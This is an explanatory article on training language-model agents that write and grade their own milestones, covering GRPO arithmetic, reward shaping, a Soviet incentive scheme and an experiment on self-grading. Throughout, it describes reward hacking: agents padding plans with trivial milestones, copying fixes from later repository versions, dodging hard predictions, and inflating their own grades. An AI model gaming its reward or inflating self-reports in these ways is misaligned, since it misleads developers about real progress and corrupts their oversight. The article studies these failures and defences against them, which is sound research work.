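# Agents that define their own milestones and are rewarded for reaching them

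## What does it mean for an agent to set and grade its own milestones?

An AI agent is a system, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by repeatedly taking an action and observing the result. Developers now give agents goals that take hundreds of actions, such as repairing software or completing an order across several web pages. A milestone is an intermediate goal. Developers often reward agents for reaching milestones during training, so that an agent can learn from an attempt that only got partway.

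Usually a person or a program outside the agent sets its milestones. In some training methods, the agent's own model writes them, and in some of these it also judges whether it has reached them. This creates a conflict of interest, because the model being trained influences the standard by which it is rewarded.

### Reward at the end of a long task

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a loop in which an agent takes an action, and its environment changes and returns a number (the reward). Over many rounds, the agent comes to favour the actions that brought high rewards. The policy is what chooses an action based on the agent's situation. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, and training adjusts its weights so that some outputs become more likely and others less. A trajectory is the full sequence of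 observations and actions in one attempt.

Suppose a developer tells an agent to repair a failing program. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment-building start-ups for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, list this among their examples of training tasks. The agent gets a code repository whose tests fail, plus an operating system and tools. When it stops, a grader runs the tests, and the agent earns 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't. This is an outcome reward, which means that it rewards completing the real task and that the environment or the designer sets it, not the policy.

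*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's reward as one amount for completing the task, another for progress at a single step, and zero otherwise. The repair task as just described has no reward for progress at a single step, and milestones add one.

Without milestones, learning is slow, partly because a pass/fail result contains so little information. It carries at most one bit, and only when the agent succeeds about half the time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) roughly estimates that a reasoning model of that period might write over 10,000 tokens (word fragments) in one attempt at a hard problem, and that an agent might write a million on a task that takes a person an hour and a half. The agent would then get at most about one bit per million tokens.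 Graded scores for partial success would raise that limit, though it isn't clear that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them.

The other difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which actions deserve the reward. If an agent reads twenty files, correctly finds the faulty function, and then writes a patch with a typo in it, the tests fail and the reward of zero applies equally to the correct search and the typo. Zhang and colleagues call this problem largely unsolved for long sequences of tool use. Agents also commonly fail partway through a task. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) found in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck midway in 48% of its attempts at a set of web tasks. A reward given only at the end scores all of those attempts the same as ones that made no progress.

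### Four attempts at one repair

Many of the experiments on self-set milestones use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy makes a group of attempts at the same task, and GRPO scores each attempt against the rest of its group. If attempt $i$ out of $G$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

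Training then makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. With an outcome reward, every token in the attempt gets the same advantage.

Suppose the agent tries the repair four times and succeeds once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is 0.433, using the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the number of attempts. So the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58.

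If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the group then gives the model nothing to learn from, apart from a separate term that some versions include to keep the model close to a reference copy. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of such a wasted group as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and $G$ is the number of attempts in the group. For an agent that repairs this program 5% of the time, 81% of groups of four are wasted. Larger groups help, but on hard tasks the group has to grow roughly in proportion to $1/p$, which takes a lot of compute.

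Now suppose the task has two milestones: reproducing the crash with a short script, and naming the function that causes it. Under the rule that Liu and colleagues use, a successful attempt still earns 1, while a failed one earns the fraction of milestones it reached. If all four attempts fail but two of them reproduce the crash, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.25, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training on this group, which had no effect without the milestones, now clearly reinforces reproducing crashes.

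The size of the bonus barely matters here, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A milestone worth 0.05 instead of 0.5 would have produced the same four advantages. When every attempt in the group fails the task, the milestones alone determine which behaviour GRPO strengthens, so whoever writes them has a good deal of control over training on the hardest tasks.

### Proposer, solver, verifier

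Setting and grading milestones involves three roles. The proposer sets a milestone or a practice task, the solver tries to reach it, and the verifier decides whether the solver did. Papers also call the proposer a challenger, conjecturer, questioner or teacher. In *CompassPlay* (2026), the proposer writes a practice task, the solver makes several attempts, and the verifier marks each attempt 1 or 0. The average of those marks is the solve rate, which measures how hard the task is for that solver.

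One model can play several of these roles if it receives a different prompt for each. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a single model both to plant bugs in real code repositories and to repair them.

The verifier may be a program, a person or a model, though Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, use the word only for checkers with soundness guarantees, such as proof checkers, and call a learned or prompted checker a judge. The verifier's quality matters a lot. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) points out that a solver can exploit an imperfect verifier, which corrupts the solver's training and any choice of tasks that depends on the solver's results. Even a test suite can be exploited. One of the researchers Barber and Denain interviewed described models that cheat by looking up later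 versions of the repository, where the fix already exists.

Different parties can set and grade the milestones. In the simplest case, an engineer writes milestones such as "reproduce the crash" and "name the faulty function", and a script checks them. Wang, Gooding and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write and check the milestones for each web task while training a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, as the policy. Milestones from a third party are still only a proxy for the real goal. Of the attempts that reached every milestone, 79% completed the task, and 40% of the successful attempts had skipped at least one milestone.

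In *HIPIF* (2026), the policy writes its own subgoals as it works through a task. Rule-based checks subtract reward when a subgoal mentions an object that isn't in the available context, or when an otherwise successful attempt contains a subgoal that ended in an error message. The environment provides the reward for the outcome.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, went further by having the policy write a short verdict before every action on whether the attempt is on track. During part of the training, a favourable verdict raises the policy's reward by up to 0.1 and an unfavourable one lowers it by up to 0.1. The environment still gives a reward of 1 for real success, the same as ten favourable verdicts at full weight.

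| Arrangement | Proposer | Solver | Verifier | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person writes the milestones | Person | Policy | Program or person | An engineer's checklist for the repair |
| Another model writes them | Second model | Policy | Second model | Wang, Gooding and colleagues |
| The policy proposes, a program verifies | Policy | Policy | Program | *HIPIF*; Wei and colleagues |
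| The policy does everything | Policy | Policy | Policy | Wang, Wu and colleagues (outcome reward stays with the environment) |

The third row simplifies how grading works in the bug-planting system of Wei and colleagues. A program runs the tests, but the policy, acting as proposer, wrote the script that runs them and the parser that reads the results. The researchers therefore run a series of automatic checks on each bug. They also restore the original test files before grading so that a solver gains nothing by tampering with them.

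### Subgoals and practice tasks

Self-set milestones come in two forms, and the proposer's reward usually differs between them.

A subgoal is part of a task that somebody else set. For example, an agent repairing a program might decide to reproduce the crash first, then do so and move on. The agent proposes and solves the subgoal in the same trajectory, and both steps share that trajectory's reward. If the agent is rewarded for reaching subgoals, it can earn that reward more reliably by choosing easy ones.

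A practice task is a whole task that the proposer writes between training rounds for the solver to train on afterwards. This setup is called a self-curriculum, or self-play. A well-known example is Absolute Zero, a 2025 system in which one model both writes and solves coding problems. The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate $s$ and is normally zero when the solver succeeds every time. The usual aim is a task that the solver solves only some of the time, because those are the tasks GRPO can learn from. *CompassPlay* gives $1-s$ as a common choice of reward for tasks with a solve rate strictly between 0 and 1.

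Reward rules for proposers differ in the task difficulty they favour. Wei and colleagues favour bugs with a low but nonzero solve rate $s$, the fraction of attempts in which the solver fixes the bug. The proposer's reward is $1 - 1.8s$ for a bug that the solver sometimes fixes, −0.8 for one that it always or never fixes, and −1 for one that fails the automatic checks. Liu and colleagues use $1 - |2s - 1|$, which peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. A bug with a solve rate of one in four gets about the same reward under both rules (0.55 and 0.5), but at one in two the reward is 0.1 under the first rule and the maximum of 1 under the second.

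The two forms can also occur together. In *Explorer-Zero*, the proposer explores a simulated environment, announces a task and then carries it out, marking subtasks as it finishes them. The system saves the environment's state at each mark, and a solver that later reaches the same state gets credit for that subtask. The proposer has therefore created a practice task with its own milestones and shown that the task can be completed. It earns a bonus for each non-redundant subtask it declares, in addition to the difficulty reward.

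### Why developers want this

Researchers have agents set and grade their own milestones mostly because having people do it is expensive. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said a single training task costs $200 to $2,000, with rare software tasks reaching $20,000. Liu and colleagues cite AppWorld, a benchmark built around simulated everyday apps, whose data took five months of human work to generate. Each task also needs a reliable check of success, and it takes many iterations to write one that a model can't game. Milestones multiply this work because each one needs its own check.

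A fixed set of tasks also becomes too easy as the agent improves. One of Barber and Denain's sources suggested that a developer might drop a task once the agent passes it about 70% of the time, while several wanted to see at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts before using a task. Somebody has to keep supplying harder tasks within that range, which a proposer that trains alongside the solver could in principle do indefinitely. Wei and colleagues go further, arguing that agents that learn from human-curated data mostly learn to replay and refine what human developers already did, and that dependence on such data is unlikely to scale forever.

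There is a separate case for letting the policy do its own grading. An outside evaluator costs extra computation, and, as Wang, Wu and colleagues argue, its judgments can become a poor fit as the policy changes and starts producing attempts unlike those the evaluator learned from. A policy that grades itself changes along with its own behaviour. (This is also what makes people nervous about it.)

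In at least some settings, people seem to be able to skip writing training tasks with little loss in performance. Liu and colleagues trained an agent without any human-written tasks, and it completed 59.7% of AppWorld's test tasks, compared with 62.7% for an agent trained on the human-written set.

### Four ways to separate the roles

Designers who want these savings without the conflict of interest have four kinds of separation available. Discussions often run them together, but they are different measures:

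- Separating the models. A model other than the one in training writes the milestones, or judges them, or both. In the repair example, a second model decides whether the agent really reproduced the crash.
- Separating the rewards. The proposer earns its reward for something other than the solver's success, such as planting bugs of middling difficulty. This is possible even when one set of weights plays both roles.
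- Checking what the proposer submits. A proposed task must pass an admission check before the solver trains on it. The check might reject a planted bug that no test detects.
- Tying proposals to an outside goal. The proposer earns credit only if its proposals help with a target that it did not choose and cannot alter, for instance a held-out collection of real bugs.

A system can have any of these without the others. Wei and colleagues use one model as both proposer and solver, but they reward the two roles differently and check every bug before the solver sees it. They also measure the agent on outside benchmarks of real software problems, though those scores don't affect the proposer's reward.

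## Why would an agent paid for its own milestones choose easy ones?

Suppose an agent earns the same bonus $b$ for reaching any milestone, whether or not the milestone helps with the real task. If it reaches milestone $m$ with probability $p(m)$, its expected bonus is $b\,p(m)$, which is highest for the milestone it is most likely to reach.

The outcome reward pushes the other way, since a useful milestone presumably makes the agent more likely to complete the task. Write $q(m)$ for the probability that the agent completes the task after setting milestone $m$, and let completion earn 1. The agent's expected reward is then

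$$q(m) + b\,p(m)$$

and an easy milestone beats a hard one if the extra bonus it brings is larger than the drop in $q$. Take the agent that repairs a failing program. Suppose that when it sets out to name the faulty function, it manages this 40% of the time and repairs the program 30% of the time. When it sets out to list the files in the repository, it always manages this, but it repairs the program only 20% of the time. With a bonus of 0.2, naming the function earns 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38 and listing the files earns 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. Listing the files wins for any bonus above about 0.17.

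Training makes high-reward behaviour more likely, so a policy that starts out setting a mixture of milestones will shift towards the ones that earn more, even if the agent never works out which those are. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards behaviour for which a high score is easier to get than real success. A policy usually has to find such behaviour by chance, but one that writes its own milestones can create the opportunity for it.

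An agent can make its milestones easy in several ways, which need different defences. It can set a goal that it has already met, such as opening a repository that is already open. A verifier can catch this by comparing the situation before and after. That comparison doesn't help if the agent splits one goal into many, such as dividing "read the file" into opening it, reading the first half and reading the second half, because each step is a real change. The agent can also set a goal too vague to fail, such as "understand the code better". Even a careful verifier has trouble with vague goals, because it's unclear what would count as missing them.

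### Padding a plan

Splitting is the most lucrative of these when every milestone earns a bonus. Let task success earn 1 and each milestone 0.2. An ambitious plan has three milestones, which the agent reaches with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and it completes the task with probability 0.3. Its expected reward is

$$0.3 + 0.2\,(0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.62$$

A padded plan has ten trivial milestones that the agent always reaches, and because they are a distraction, it completes the task with probability 0.1. Its expected reward is

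$$0.1 + 0.2 \times 10 = 2.1$$

The padded plan receives more than three times as much reward as the ambitious plan but succeeds only a third as often. Three trivial milestones would have been enough to give it the higher reward (0.7 against 0.62). Shrinking the bonus only raises the number of trivial milestones needed, to 22 if the bonus is 0.01 per milestone.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in mathematics models trained on scores for each step of an answer. A separate model gave the scores, but the model being trained decided what steps to write. The usual method adds up the scores of all later steps, so the possible reward or penalty grows with the number of steps. In one training example, the opening steps only described how to approach the problem and got good scores, while the steps that tried to solve it contained errors and got bad scores.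 The model learned to write the "thinking" steps and leave out the solution.

An obvious fix is to cap the total. Suppose the agent earns a bonus of $c$ times the share of its milestones that it reached, so that ten milestones earn no more than one. The ambitious plan reaches 1.6 of its 3 milestones on average, which gives $0.3 + 0.533c$, while the padded plan gives $0.1 + c$. Padding wins when

$$c > \frac{0.3 - 0.1}{1 - 0.533} \approx 0.43$$

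So a small enough cap protects against this padded plan, but not against a subtler one in which the agent keeps its three real milestones and adds seven trivial ones. If the additions don't lower task success, the agent reaches 86% of its milestones instead of 53%, and it earns more at any positive $c$.

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model under almost exactly this rule. The reward was 0.6 for a favourable verdict on the whole answer plus 0.4 times the share of steps that a grader model marked correct. If we rescale the reward so that the verdict earns 1, $c$ is about 0.67. The trained model chose where each step ended, and it began splitting simple arithmetic into extra steps. A problem it solved in 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later. Of the four reward formulas they compared, this one produced the lowest test accuracy.

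Changing how milestones are counted can reverse the problem instead of removing it. In another of Rahman and colleagues' formulas, each correct step earned one divided by the number of steps, and the policy ended up putting whole solutions into a single step. Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum of step scores with the minimum, so an answer scores only as high as its worst step. With the minimum, training no longer collapsed at the start, and it matched the results of training on verified answers in about 30% as many training steps. Adding a trivial milestone doesn't raise the reward under this rule, but dropping a hard one still can, and a plan with one trivial milestone earns the full reward. Cheng and colleagues list one-step and even zero-step answers among the exploits.

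### What GRPO does with the bonus

Comparing expected rewards shows which plan training would eventually favour, but GRPO only compares the attempts within a group. If every attempt in a group earns the same additional bonus $b$, the group's mean also rises by $b$ and its standard deviation stays the same, so

$$\frac{(r_i + b) - (\bar{r} + b)}{\mathrm{std}(r)} = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\mathrm{std}(r)} = A_i$$

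where $\bar{r}$ is the mean before the bonus. The bonus cancels. An agent that always reaches ten trivial milestones gets no encouragement from them, even though they account for most of its reward.

Drift therefore depends on differences between attempts. Suppose all four attempts at the repair fail, but the agent sets and reaches 2, 2, 3 and 5 trivial milestones in them. At 0.2 per milestone, the rewards are 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, and the advantages are about −0.82, −0.82, 0 and +1.63. Training makes the attempt with five milestones more likely, although it was no better at repairing the program. The next group will probably contain more milestones on average, and the attempt with the most will again get the highest advantage.

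Groups in which the outcome reward gives no guidance are common. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimated from recorded solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect. In those groups, even a tiny bonus steers the training. Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, at least avoids magnifying a small bonus. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dropping the division improved performance when rewards were frequent but noisy, and made little difference when rewards only marked answers as right or wrong.

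The pressure to add trivial milestones disappears once every attempt contains the maximum number of them, because their rewards then cancel out. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) examines the effect of restoring a training signal to a group of identical successes by adding artificial attempts with a reward of zero. Doing this to a group of padded plans would start rewarding the padding again.

Saturation doesn't undo the drift. Suppose the agent pads its plan in three attempts and fails each time, earning 2.0 per attempt. In a fourth attempt it follows the ambitious plan, reaches all three milestones and repairs the program, but earns only 1.6. The successful attempt gets an advantage of −1.73 and each failure gets +0.58, so GRPO makes the success less likely. A capped bonus with $c$ below 1 avoids this extreme case, because any success then earns more than any failure. Among failures, though,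 padded attempts still earn more than those that tried something hard.

Meanwhile, the outcome reward provides less signal as the success rate falls, because more groups contain only successes or only failures. With four attempts per group, this happens in about 25% of groups if the agent succeeds 30% of the time, and in 66% if it succeeds 10% of the time. A policy that has drifted into padding its milestones therefore also learns more slowly from the real task, even in groups where the milestone rewards cancel.

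### Bonuses that the agent has to give back

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to reward progress without changing which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 under the name potential-based shaping, and Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, works out what it requires when attempts come to an end. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, which is usually higher nearer the goal. Whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it earns an extra

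$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, the agent simply earns the rise in potential, or loses the fall. Over an attempt that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, these extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That term is the same for every attempt from the same starting point, so shaping can't change which policy gets the most reward.

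If the potential is 0.2 times the number of milestones reached so far and falls to zero at the end, the agent with the padded plan collects 2.0 along the way and gives back 2.0 on the last step. The padded plan's expected reward is then 0.1 and the ambitious plan's is 0.3, the same as without milestones.

The potential must drop to zero at the end. Otherwise the agent keeps the final potential, and the two plans again earn 2.1 and 0.62. An ordinary milestone bonus is potential-based shaping without this drop. Grześ gives an example with two end states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. For any $\gamma$ above about 0.1, the agent prefers the one with no reward. The potential must also be zero wherever the agent is when an attempt runs out of time, as attempts by language-model agents often do. Rewarding each milestone only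 once does not replace this drop. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly but can still change which attempts earn the most reward.

Milestone rewards that the agent later has to give back can still help it learn, because of when they arrive. A reward of 0.2 arrives at the step where the agent reproduces the crash, and an algorithm that estimates the value of individual steps can learn from that. The basic version of GRPO, however, uses only one total per attempt. Correct shaping adds the same constant to every total, and the constant cancels, so the model learns as little as before from a group in which all attempts fail. With whole-attempt rewards, shaping therefore removes every effect of the milestones, including the gain from padding.

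This helps explain why developers who use shaping for language-model agents rarely keep the full guarantee. Wang, Gooding and colleagues, who rewarded their web agent for reaching milestones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, say that exact shaping is rarely practical and that they follow a looser version. *TACO* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools, applies a shaping-like reward to whole attempts under GRPO. Its theory section therefore presents the theorem as an argument for the form of the reward and states that there is no end-to-end guarantee.

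### Shaping with scores from a language model

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, propose keeping the guarantee. A language model writes a list of subgoals and scores, from 0 to 1, how close the current state is to the current subgoal. The potential is that score times a constant $c$. A separate policy chooses the actions. They argue that even arbitrarily wrong scores would then only slow learning, without changing which policies are optimal. In a numerical check on a toy problem with three states, the best policy stayed the same under potentials 10 to 20 times as large as the real reward.

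However, the scheme has a gap where one subgoal gives way to the next, because their formula uses the old subgoal for both terms of the difference. As the agent completes a subgoal, its score rises from about 0 to 1 and the agent earns about $c$. On the next step the formula starts from the new subgoal's score, which is near 0, so the agent never gives the $c$ back. With $c = 0.2$ and $\gamma$ close to 1, ten easy subgoals earn about 2.0, as in the padded plan. A subgoal that the agent has already met earns nothing, because its score starts at 1, but splitting one goal into ten still earns the extra reward. Scoring the new state against the new subgoal would restore the telescoping sum. The toy problem has no subgoals, so it couldn't reveal this gap. It also has only one end state, so it couldn't reveal the problem that Grześ describes.

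The gap matters more because language models write long plans even when nothing rewards them for it. Hounwanou and colleagues asked Qwen-2.5 14B to plan 20 simple grid-world tasks. Its plans averaged 8 subgoals, compared with about 3.6 in the human-written plans. Roughly five subgoals per plan matched nothing in the human version, and a typical one was "Turn left to face the wall."

Their trial of the whole system doesn't test shaping, because they set $c$ to zero to save computation. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which proves a version of the theorem for controlling language-model agents, also sets the potential to zero in its experiments. So neither shows whether policy-invariant shaping speeds up learning for such agents.

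Both proofs also rely on a potential that the policy can't choose for itself. The potential may change during training; *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on an earlier result that the guarantee still holds in that case. But *Length Value Model* (2026) cautions that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential updates together with the policy. For example, the telescoping sum leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is harmless as long as it's the same for every attempt. If the policy writes the scores, it can earn more by giving its starting position a very low score. A policy that rewards itself for favourable verdicts, as in the Self-Guide system of Wang, Wu and colleagues, can earn more even more simply, by issuing favourable verdicts.

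A policy can also influence its potential without writing its own scores. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents that predicted features of their next observation before each action. A program scored each prediction against what the agent then saw, so the agent could not inflate its score. The extra reward was 0.1 times the change in prediction score from one step to the next. This could add at most 0.1 over an entire attempt, while completing a household task in the text-based simulator ALFWorld earned 10.

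All eleven runs that kept this reward and GRPO's usual normalisation collapsed. On ALFWorld, prediction accuracy rose to nearly 100% while task success fell to nearly zero. The agents had found situations in which the next observation was easy to predict, and they stayed there. Cutting the multiplier from 0.1 to 0.01 didn't help, because the normalisation cancels it when all attempts fail. The telescoping sum didn't prevent the collapse either, because this implementation compared individual steps with one another and didn't use the total. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance returned to the level of agents without the extra reward. A related reward for confidence saturated quickly and caused no collapse, as one would expect if the damage comes from differences in reward within a group.

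These agents were predicting observations, and their milestones were at most implicit. Still, the result suggests that a strict verifier may not be enough, because the agents' predictions were accurate but they had arranged to make easy predictions.

*Tev* (2026), a system for training agents on long tasks, deliberately gives up the guarantee because its progress reward is meant to give credit for partial progress. Its scorer awards credit for matching correct intermediate and final results, and any attempt that passes outscores any that fails. That ordering wouldn't be enough if the policy could write its own milestones. Suppose success earns 1, a failed attempt earns the share of milestones it reached, and the ambitious plan succeeds exactly when it reaches all three milestones. The ambitious plan then earns about 0.53 on average, while the padded plan earns 1 every time. *Tev* avoids this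 problem because its policy can't change what counts as progress. Its scorer also shares no code with the verifier that judges success, and none of the cheating strategies its designers tried earned any credit.

### Can a payment rule make a self-set target honest?

So far the agent has had no reason to aim high, because a hard milestone earns the same as an easy one. Economists met this problem in Soviet factories. A factory manager who earned a bonus for meeting a production target would understate what the factory could do in order to get a lower target. A reform that began in 1971 let the factory choose its target but paid more for a higher one. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, analysed the rule. If the factory announces target $t$ and then produces $y$, its bonus is

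$$\begin{cases} B + \beta t + \alpha\,(y - t) & \text{if } y \ge t \\ B + \beta t - \gamma\,(t - y) & \text{if } y < t \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } 0 < \alpha < \beta < \gamma$$

Here $\gamma$ is a penalty rate, not the discount factor. Each unit that the factory promises and delivers earns $\beta$. A unit beyond the target earns only $\alpha$, and each unit short of it costs $\gamma$.

Suppose an agent under this scheme announces how many of 20 hidden tests its repair will pass. Let $B = 0$, $\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 1.3$, which fits the Soviet guideline that $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ should differ from $\beta$ by at least 30%. If the agent knows that it will pass 12, its best choice is to announce 12, which earns 12. Announcing 8 earns 8 + 0.7 × 4 = 10.8, and announcing 16 earns 16 − 1.3 × 4 = 10.8.

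Usually the agent won't know. Consider raising the target slightly, by one small unit. If the result turns out to reach the target, the agent gains $\beta$ and loses $\alpha$, because a bonus unit has become a promised one. If the result falls short, the agent gains $\beta$ and loses $\gamma$. The best target is where these balance:

$$(\beta - \alpha)\,P(y \ge t) = (\gamma - \beta)\,P(y < t)$$

Since the two probabilities add up to 1, this gives

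$$P(y < t) = \frac{\beta - \alpha}{\gamma - \alpha}$$

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so the agent announces its median result. If it thinks any result from 0 to 20 is equally likely, it announces 10. Raising $\gamma$ to 2.2 lowers the right-hand side to 0.2 and the target to 4, and lowering $\gamma$ to 1.075 raises them to 0.8 and 16. The designer can therefore choose how ambitious the targets are without knowing what the agent can do. With a flat bonus for reaching a self-set target, the best target is always zero.

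The derivation assumes an agent that maximises its expected pay. Weitzman shows that a risk-averse factory would choose a lower target. GRPO doesn't exactly maximise expected reward either, because it rescales the rewards within each group, so the targets it produced might differ somewhat from those the formula predicts.

More importantly, someone other than the agent has to measure $y$. An agent that grades its own result can announce 20, report 20 and collect the maximum, and models that grade their own work do inflate their grades. The agent also mustn't choose the units. Weitzman assumes a fixed mix of products, so that a factory can't raise its output by switching to something easier to make. If an agent measures progress by counting its own milestones, it can split each one into ten, and both $t$ and $y$ go up tenfold. Weitzman's rule makes an agent forecast its progress honestly on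 a scale that somebody else set, but doesn't make it choose a good scale.

A designer who can measure $y$ could reward $y$ directly, without a target. Weitzman's reason for having a target is that planners need to know in advance what each factory will produce, because other factories depend on it. For an AI agent, an honest target could similarly help a developer decide how much computation to spend on a task, or when to call in a person. But it wouldn't provide the feedback along the way that made milestones attractive.

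The main objection to the Soviet scheme was that targets ratchet upwards. Planners tend to base next year's expectations on this year's results, so a factory that does well makes its own future targets harder to meet. In the actual scheme, planners began with a tentative target, and the factory gained $\beta$ for each unit it went above that target and lost $\beta$ for each unit it fell below. Suppose a factory produces one extra unit, as promised, in the last year of a five-year plan, and the planners respond by raising the tentative target by half a unit for each of the next five years. The factory gains $\beta$ once and then loses $0.5\beta$ five times, so it would do better to hold back.

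Weitzman acknowledged this problem but left it out of his model. He thought that fixing targets and bonus rates for five years at a time would greatly reduce the problem without removing it, and he wanted to see how the scheme worked in practice before judging it. Snowberger (1977), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, began to analyze the problem by extending the model to two periods. Grigoriadis states in lecture slides that letting factories propose their own targets did not work in practice because of the ratchet. The slides are thin evidence about what happened in Soviet industry, but the objection is logically sound.

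It's less clear that the objection carries over to AI training. Developers have reason to raise targets, since tasks become too easy as an agent improves, and self-curricula get harder by design. But ordinary GRPO scores each attempt only against others in the current group. An attempt that does badly gets no credit for the easier tasks that might follow, so training doesn't directly push the policy to hold back. The objection would apply fully to an agent whose reward covered several rounds of target-setting, and perhaps to one capable enough to work out what its developers will do with its score.

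## What happens when the agent, or a copy of it, decides whether it succeeded?

An agent that sets its own milestones can choose easy ones. If it also grades its own work, it can report success without reaching them. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained language models that graded their own answers, and compared the results when the grade was used as the reward and when it wasn't.

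### When the grade is the reward

Wireheading means tampering with the measurement of reward instead of doing the task the reward is meant to encourage. The name comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres compulsively stimulated themselves instead of seeking food. In Africa and Ting's setting, the model writes an answer $y$ and then gives it a grade $g$ between 0 and 1. If the reward is $g$, the model chooses its own reward.

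Their lemma says that giving the top grade then beats honest work. It has three assumptions:

- Some action always earns the maximum reward of 1. Here, that action is giving a grade of 1.
- The model can take that action in every situation.
- Honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, and $r_{\text{task}}$ is below 1.

With a discount factor of $\gamma$, a model that gives itself full marks in every round earns $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. A model that works honestly for one round, and then does whatever pays best, earns at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The gap between them is at least

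$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0$$

So a model whose honest grades would average 0.9 gives up at least 0.1 each time it grades honestly, whatever the discount factor.

The lemma describes the best policy but doesn't show that training will find it. A perfect answer and gibberish receive the same reward if both are graded 1, so the lemma predicts inflated grades and no pressure to improve, but not necessarily worse answers. If the environment also rewards real success, as in the Self-Guide system, the model has a reason to inflate its grades and a separate reason to do the task.

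Africa and Ting tested the prediction on two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: labelling film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. They trained the models with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO that compares each reward with a running average of earlier ones.

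| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | Reward | Result on summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside reward | No | Score against a reference summary | Accuracy about 0.20 |
| Grade ignored | Yes | Score against a reference summary | Grade inflation about 0.55 |
| Grade is the reward | Yes | The model's own grade | Reward about 0.95, accuracy about 0.05, grade inflation about 0.92 |

When its own grade was the reward, Llama quickly learned to give its summaries nearly full marks, while their accuracy stayed at about a quarter of the level reached with the outside reward. Inflation was smaller on film reviews, at about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the sums right. Africa and Ting suggest that more capable models may treat inflation and task success as two sources of reward that add up. However, reward in this condition depended only on the grade,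 so correct sums were neither rewarded nor penalised. It seems more likely that Mistral kept an ability it already had.

These grades had no effect on the reward, yet they were inflated by 0.55. Africa and Ting interpret this as ordinary overconfidence, but the way accuracy was measured could also explain it. "Accuracy" on summaries is a ROUGE score, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. A good summary in different words scores low, and few summaries come near 1. If accuracy in this condition was close to the 0.20 in the outside-reward condition, the model gave itself about 0.75 on average. A fair grader who thought the summaries deserved seven or eight out of ten would show the same inflation.

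The other two tasks support this reading. On those tasks, a score of 1 means correct, and inflation was near zero or negative when the grade didn't count. But these results also fit the explanation that models overrate themselves more when quality is hard to judge, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Having a third party grade the same summaries on the model's own scale could separate them.

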